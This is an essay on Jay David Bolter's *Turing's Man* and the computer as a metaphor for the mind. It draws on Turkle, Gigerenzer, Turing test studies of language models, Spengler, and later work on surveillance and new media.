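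A network can therefore pick up patterns that nobody has put into words, such as the difference between a polite refusal and an irritated one. Bolter's argument that a computer must leave out whatever hasn't been put into words does not apply to networks, although they still miss whatever leaves no trace in their training data. Networks also weaken Ayer's objection about induction, because they generalize from examples without anyone first working out the formal theory he thought was missing. But they still run on digital computers, and a Turing machine could do the same arithmetic more slowly. Their success is evidence against the view that the mind is a graph of labels, but not against the broader idea that it is an information processor.

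### Do people see themselves as computers?

Sherry Turkle, who taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), spent six years studying how people relate to computers and interviewed more than four hundred people, about half of them children. One MIT student, whom Turkle calls Mark, is a clear example of Bolter's Turing's man. Mark pictured his brain as a row of tiny processors along a trough. Each processor holds one piece of knowledge, such as what a penguin looks like, and drops it into the trough when something there is relevant. Mark thought consciousness was only a passive awareness of the strongest signals, so free will was an illusion. When Turkle asked about emotions, he offered to model them on paper.

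Other students reacted differently. Steve and Paul took the same introductory computing course. Steve began to suspect that his sense of being in control of himself was an illusion, while Paul considered the idea, rejected it, and came to define himself as what a computer is not. Turkle concluded that computers "evoke rather than determine thinking", and she called technological determinism "certainly wrong". Mark thought his theory was his own, but Turkle traced most of it to ideas current at MIT's AI laboratory, so he had learned it from people as well as from machines.

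Turkle's interviews raise a further difficulty for Bolter, who expected people to take on the computer's rigid qualities. A sculptor named Jordan bought a chess computer and at first saw no likeness between its play and his own, because it only followed rules. He changed his mind when he heard that it used rules of thumb, which seemed to him more like intuition. Turkle found in many interviews that people accepted the comparison more easily when the machine seemed less rigid.

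Turkle chose people for whom computers were unusually important, so her interviews show that the change Bolter described can happen, but not how common it was. She thought such people were early examples of a wider change. She also heard computer terms outside laboratories. At lunch, a young woman at the next table talked about "reprogramming yourself to live alone".

Such phrases are weak evidence of belief, since people who talk of "letting off steam" do not think they are steam engines. Neil Postman, an American media critic, took such language more seriously. In *Technopoly*, Postman (1992) gives examples such as "hard wiring" and "retrieving data", and writes that the computer redefines humans as "information processors" and nature as information to be processed. This is nearly Bolter's wording. Postman names Bolter and *Turing's Man* earlier in the same paragraph and lists the book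 in his bibliography, though he attaches no note to the sentence itself, so his agreement is not independent support for Bolter's view.

The history of psychology provides a better test, because psychologists put their ideas about the mind in print. In *Ninety Years of Mental Metaphors*, Gentner and Grudin examined the metaphors for mental life in one American psychology journal from the 1890s onward. They found that early psychologists mostly compared the mind to a space or a living being, and that these comparisons later became less common.

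Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Mind as Computer*, proposed an explanation for such changes that they call the "tools-to-theories heuristic". Scientists who use a tool every day begin to model their theories on it, and their colleagues accept those theories once they use the tool too. Simon learned to program an IBM computer in the summer of 1954 and later that summer began to think of people as symbol-manipulating systems. Most psychologists resisted the idea for years. In the mid-1960s, Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies ran its computer for an average of 83 hours a week, but 56 of those hours went to debugging and maintenance, and as late as 1969 the center had not used it to simulate thinking. According to Gigerenzer and Goldstein, psychologists accepted the idea after personal computers reached their laboratories in the late 1970s.

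The timing roughly fits Bolter's view that long, close work with computers changes how people think. Simon estimated that the number of researchers at his own university who took the new approach had doubled or tripled between about 1973 and 1979, but the first Apple computers went on sale only in 1976 and 1977, so personal computers cannot explain the early part of that growth. Simon agreed that people's unfamiliarity with computers had held his ideas back. He added that only people who were already wondering how humans process information could have seen the computer as a model of thought, and called it a matter of "chicken and egg". This supports the moderate version of Bolter's idea, in which a technology favours ideas that some people already hold.

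### Bolter's forecasts and the record

In his 1950 paper, Turing proposed an "imitation game", now called the Turing test. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden players, a machine and a human, and has to say which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits (roughly 125 megabytes) would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes.

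Bolter wrote in 1984 that this prediction would probably fail, and he was right. Ayer doubted it too, because he thought engineers could not build a machine with enough knowledge and cunning in time. The cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen later ran a series of Turing tests on language models. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) reported a public online test. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) used a controlled experiment in which each judge talked to one partner for five minutes. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) returned to the three-player form. Judges from two separate populations talked to a human and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then chose which was human.

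| Year | Best system | How often judges took it for a human | Same figure for ELIZA | Same figure for real humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 49.7% | 22% | 66% |
| 2024 | GPT-4 | 54% | 22% | 67% |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 73% | 23% | 27% (when paired with GPT-4.5) |

In 2025, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1 had instructions to adopt a humanlike persona. LLaMa-3.1 won 56% of the time, which was not significantly different from the humans it competed with. GPT-4o, the baseline, won only 21%. A machine had passed Turing's threshold by a wide margin, twenty-five years later than he had predicted.

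The threshold is low. ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly turns a user's statements back into questions, fell only seven points short of it. Postman had written that ELIZA showed how easy it was to meet Turing's test, but by these figures ELIZA narrowly failed.

The judges' reasons also bear on Bolter's argument. In the 2023 test, Jones and Bergen found that judges relied mainly on linguistic style (35%) and on social and emotional traits (27%). If people had come to see themselves chiefly as information processors, one might expect the judges to identify humans by the quality of their reasoning. The judges may simply have used whatever clues worked, but many of the people Turkle interviewed also named love, sensuality and emotion when explaining how they differed from computers.

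Turing's second prediction is closer to Bolter's interests. He expected that by the end of the century people would be able to speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". Postman disputed the idea in 1992, and philosophers still do, although people now talk casually about language models thinking.

Bolter also wrote that it would be "a long time" before anyone could give a home computer a copy of *The New York Times* and expect a reliable summary. It took about four decades, and language models now routinely summarize newspapers. He was less accurate about how this would happen, because these models developed from the brain machines he had dismissed as toys.

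Bolter's most important forecast was that AI would become more influential as a way of looking at the mind "regardless of the success of the programs themselves". Turkle wrote in her introduction to the 2005 edition of her book that the idea of the mind as a program had been controversial in 1984, but that computational metaphors for the mind had since become "banal". The metaphor had spread, as Bolter predicted, even though no program had yet passed the Turing test.

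Bolter expected the computer to lose its leading place eventually, when "a new machine or technique will provide us with new metaphors". The neural network is a plausible candidate, although it runs on computers. It suggests a mind shaped by experience, whereas the computer suggested one that follows a program. But McCulloch and Pitts based their nets on nerve cells, so comparing the brain to a neural network means explaining it with a simplified picture of itself. Comparing the mind to a computer similarly relies on a simplified picture of a clerk.

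## Why did Bolter find the computer age closer to ancient Greece than to modern Europe?

Bolter thought working with computers would revive some ancient Greek habits of mind, such as accepting limits and treating knowledge as a skill. He contrasted these with the modern European wish to understand everything in depth and overcome every limit. His comparison describes programming well but simplifies Greek thought, and the computer industry has not adopted the modesty he hoped for.

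Bolter saw the computer age as a mixture of ancient Greece and modern Europe rather than a return to Greece. In a passage Ziman quotes in the London Review of Books, Bolter calls computer technology "a curious combination of ancient and Western European technical qualities". Turing's man inherits traits from both and so differs from both. Bolter counted himself among "the last generation of the Western European mentality", who would have to get used to living with people of another kind.

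The Greeks and Turing's man share a way of working and an idea of what counts as knowing something. The resemblance does not extend to their pictures of nature because, as Knox reports, a universe of data is even further from the living Greek cosmos than a clockwork universe is.

### Faustian man

Faust is the scholar of German legend who bargains with the devil for knowledge and power. Bolter used "Faustian" for the Western European drive to gain power through ever deeper knowledge. The German writer Oswald Spengler had already called Western culture as a whole "Faustian" in *The Decline of the West* (1918–22), with Goethe's version of the story in mind.

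Spengler believed that every great culture has a "prime symbol", a basic picture of reality that shapes its art, religion and mathematics. For the Greeks and Romans it was the single solid body, and for the Faustian West it was limitless space. He saw this difference in their buildings, with the Greek temple compact enough to take in at a glance and the Gothic cathedral drawing the eye upward and into the distance.

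Bolter's comparison looks much like Spengler's. Spengler thought the Greeks distrusted the infinite, had little interest in inner development and lacked a real sense of history. Bolter also thought they distrusted infinity and cared about outward form, and he feared that the computer age would lose its sense of history. His *Daedalus* essay does not mention Spengler, and neither do the reviews by Lehmann-Haupt, Ziman and Ayer, so the reviews do not show whether the book acknowledges him.

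Spengler thought a culture's symbol comes from its soul and that its machines express that symbol, as its music does, whereas Bolter thought machines help supply a culture's picture of the world. Spengler also held that no prime symbol ever returns, which would rule out even a partial revival of Greek thinking. Genealogies of Modernity's *Oswald Spengler and the Singularity* warns that schemes on this scale can become too reductive. It adds that counterexamples to Spengler are easy to find, and the same is true of Bolter.

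### The comparison point by point

According to the bookseller Labyrinth Books' description of the book, classical philosophers and computer programmers share a suspicion of infinity, an acceptance of limits on human achievement and a belief that results matter more than motives. Lehmann-Haupt adds the contrasts between skill and understanding and between surface and depth. The table combines the two summaries, but its European entries on infinity, limits and motives are inferences from the contrast, since neither summary states them.

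| | Ancient Greeks | Western Europeans | Turing's man | Feature of computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinity | Suspicion | Attraction | Suspicion | Finite memory and separate steps |
| Limits on achievement | Acceptance | Effort to overcome them | Acceptance | Programs that must fit a fixed amount of time and memory |
| Knowledge | A skill, like spinning | Deep understanding, which brings power | A skill, like giving the right answer | Success measured by output |
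| Results or motives | Results | Motives | Results | Simulation by trial and error |
| Surface or depth | Surface | Depth | Surface | Inner workings that users never see |

Bolter's closest match between the computer age and ancient Greece is in how they treat infinity. A computer cannot store all the digits of one third, so it usually keeps a rounded value, and it can never finish listing the whole numbers. Ayer pointed out in The New York Review of Books that Turing set no limit on the length of his machine's tape. But at any moment the machine has used only a finite stretch of it, though it can always use more. Aristotle accepted infinity in this sense, since he thought people could always count one more but could never have all the numbers at once. Modern European mathematicians went further, and by the late nineteenth century Georg Cantor was comparing the sizes of completed infinite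 sets.

Not all Greeks shared Aristotle's caution about infinity, since the atomists believed in infinitely many atoms in an infinite void. Bolter's view of computers is also out of date. Lehmann-Haupt learned from the book that computers "aren't really all that good at doing mathematics" because they cannot handle infinity. Programs now prove theorems about infinite sets by writing finite proofs, as human mathematicians do.

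Chess is an example of working within limits. Ayer repeats a passage Bolter took from the chess player David Levy, who put the number of possible games at more than 10¹²⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the universe. A computer would need millions of years to check them all for a single move, so the programmer has to settle for a program that looks some way ahead and plays well enough. Ziman agreed that programming is a disciplined craft that allows "no transgressing of boundaries of time and memory space", but he only asked whether Greek pottery and temple-building were like that too.

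A programmer's limits change much faster than a potter's, however. The cheapest Apple II of 1977 had four kilobytes of memory, and a phone with eight gigabytes has about two million times as much. Programmers who ran out of room could often solve the problem by waiting for the next machine. They learned to expect limits to disappear, which is closer to the attitude Bolter called Faustian.

Lehmann-Haupt quotes Bolter on knowledge: "For Turing's man, knowledge is a process, a skill". A potter shows that she knows how to make a pot by making one, and a person or a computer shows knowledge by giving the right answer to the right question. Bolter's account fits the potters of Athens better than its philosophers, who wanted more than skill. Aristotle wrote in the *Metaphysics* that master craftsmen are wiser than manual workers because they know the causes of what they do. In Plato's *Gorgias*,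 Socrates refuses to call cookery a craft because the cook cannot explain why it works.

Europeans sometimes acted before they understood. Engineers had been building and improving steam engines for more than a century when Sadi Carnot worked out in 1824 what limits their efficiency.

The contrast between results and motives is the weakest of the five. The tragedy of Oedipus can support it, since he brings a plague on his city by unknowingly killing his father. But Athenian law distinguished intentional from unintentional killing, and Aristotle thought an act was fully virtuous only if the person chose it for its own sake. In modern Europe, Immanuel Kant found moral worth in the motive, but Jeremy Bentham judged actions by their consequences.

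Bolter's argument about simulation is better. In *Daedalus*, he contrasts the mathematician, who wants an exact solution and a proof, with the programmer running a simulation, who proceeds by "educated trial and error" and weighs options to get the most benefit for the least harm. This approach resembles the Greek ideal of balance that Lehmann-Haupt found in the book, and the argument does not depend on what any Greek thought about guilt.

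Turing's man also keeps one European habit, analysis. He has to analyse more thoroughly than most scientists, because a program will not run until someone has broken the task into explicit steps. But in Bolter's words, he "analyzes not primarily to understand but to act". Once the program gives the right answers, a deeper explanation "adds nothing to the program's operational success".

### Psychoanalysis and artificial intelligence

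Bolter's clearest example of surface and depth is a comparison in *Daedalus* between AI and psychoanalysis, which he calls "analysis in the old style". Sigmund Freud pictured the mind as layered, with the instincts of the id buried beneath the more rational ego and superego. A psychoanalyst explains what patients do by uncovering their repressed childhood memories. The work never really ends, because nobody can fully uncover the id.

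An AI program of the early 1980s had no such layers. Its network of labelled symbols was flat, and its programmer had succeeded once the program produced the right output. Bolter quotes Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI, who suspected that people call a mental performance intelligent, or a theorem deep, mainly because they don't yet understand it. Bolter disagreed that understanding something must make it trivial, since physicists find the world stranger the more they learn about subatomic particles. He thought AI researchers felt they reached the bottom of the mind quickly because they had mapped it into a structure with no depth.

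Bolter mentions that some programmers simulated paranoia, and he takes this as another case in which symbols replaced depth. The best-known of these programs, PARRY, is a poor example, because its author wanted realistic output as evidence for a hidden cause of paranoia. Kenneth Colby, a psychiatrist with psychoanalytic training, wrote it in the early 1970s to test a theory that paranoid people blame others to avoid humiliation. Psychiatrists who read transcripts could not reliably tell PARRY from real patients.

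Ziman agreed with Bolter that simulation was "essentially superficial", and gave weather forecasting as an example. A computer takes temperature, pressure and wind at points around the globe and calculates how they will change, but a person has to look at the resulting map to see that a front has moved in from the Atlantic. This shows that the program lacked the concept of a front, which is different from lacking depth in Bolter's sense. A weather model calculates from the physical causes of weather, which is partly why forecasters trust it.

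Neural networks have further changed the contrast. The programmer who drew Bolter's shopping graph would have known every circle in it, but engineers who train a large network often cannot say why it gave a particular answer. Some researchers now examine the inside of networks to find out. Like Freud, they are looking for hidden causes, although Bolter expected the computer to make people stop looking for them.

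### What Bolter feared and hoped

According to Labyrinth Books, Bolter feared that computers would weaken our sense of the historical and intellectual context of human achievements. This fear follows from his account of knowledge, since someone who judges an answer only by whether it works has little reason to ask who first gave it or what they were arguing against. Computers have also let historians search vast archives that they could hardly have searched in 1984. But Bolter was worried about context rather than access, and a keyword search can return a sentence without the book around it.

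Bolter hoped that computers would offer new ways of thinking about intellectual freedom, creativity and the conservation of scarce resources. The hope about conservation depends on programmers applying a lesson from their work to the rest of life. A person who has to fit every program into a fixed memory might come to see oil and farmland as fixed too, and stop expecting endless growth.

Programmers may still be as careful with memory as Bolter thought, but their care has not stopped the companies that employ them from using more electricity. In *Energy and AI* (2025), the International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024 and projected that they would use about 945 in 2030.

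### The forecast about totalitarianism

Bolter thought the computer age might prevent the all-seeing state of George Orwell's novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, which many people in 1984 feared computers would help to create. He argued that totalitarian leaders had harnessed the Faustian will, the readiness of whole populations to commit themselves to a single great purpose. Turing's man lacks that intensity and "does not speak of 'destiny' but rather of 'options'". An age of such people might produce no Michelangelo or Goethe, but it would also be less likely to produce a Hitler or a Napoleon. If anything, Bolter expected such an age to lean toward anarchy.

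Lehmann-Haupt, who quotes the passage at length, wrote that this "may be whistling past the graveyard", though he also thought it made "a kind of homely sense".

Research on China supports his doubt. *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges* (Dizikes, 2023) describes a study by the economist Martin Beraja and colleagues, which found that China's investment in facial recognition helps the government repress dissent and may also speed up the technology's development. Beraja, quoted in Democracy Digest, explains that where there is more unrest, local police forces and other agencies buy more facial-recognition systems, which then seem to discourage further unrest. The purchases also stimulate innovation.

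*The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, an article in the Journal of Democracy, is more sceptical about how far such control can go. It accepts that digital surveillance can silence people, identify opponents and extend coercion, at least in the short run, but doubts that a government can predict and prevent opposition on a large scale. Any system that tries needs a threshold for suspicion, which will flag many harmless people if set low and miss real opponents if set high. The article describes China as swinging between tight controls and abrupt relaxation.

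Neither work tests Bolter's claim about character. He predicted that computers would be incompatible with totalitarianism "at least in its classic form", which relied on mass devotion to a leader. A government that watches its citizens through cameras can do without their devotion. This also makes his forecast less comforting, because people who think in terms of options may be unlikely to join a mass movement but still able to run a database of suspects. Surveillance needs only willing technicians, and Bolter himself doubted that engineers could stop a technology by refusing to work on it.

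### Many media and no cultural centre

Bolter predicted in *Daedalus* that people would soon regard the computer as "a full-fledged medium of verbal and visual communication". His later work dealt with the computer as a medium. Salon's author note, *Jay David Bolter*, identifies him as a professor of new media at the Georgia Institute of Technology.

In *Remediation* (1998), Bolter and Richard Grusin argue that new media are presented as improved versions of older ones, and that older media change in response. CNN's website borrowed the immediacy of its television news, and television news began to fill the screen with panels of text and pictures, like a web page. Bolter and Grusin find the same process in several centuries of Western images. A seventeenth-century painting of a church interior and a virtual-reality headset are both meant to make viewers forget the medium and feel present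 in the scene.

*Turing's Man* divides history into ages, each with its own technology, whereas *Remediation* follows one process through all of them. Bolter and Grusin also write that no medium today seems to do its cultural work "in isolation from other media", or from social and economic forces. This statement rejects technological determinism much more plainly than anything Bolter wrote in 1984.

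In *The Digital Plenitude: The Decline of Elite Culture and the Rise of New Media* (2019), Bolter argues that Western societies no longer agree on which arts matter most. Classical music and literary novels now sit beside pop songs and video games in a mass of work too large for anyone to survey.

It is hard to reconcile a single defining technology with this account. Almost all these media now run on computers, but a defining technology must also shape how people see themselves, and they now have several self-images to choose from. *Remediation* has separate chapters on the "virtual self" and the "networked self", and a person who thinks of herself as a set of connections to other people is not quite Turing's man. Still, people in a culture can share a metaphor for the mind even if they disagree about art. The later books are therefore compatible with the computer being a defining technology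 in psychology, but not with the claim Lehmann-Haupt found in *Turing's Man*, that each important era has a single defining technology.
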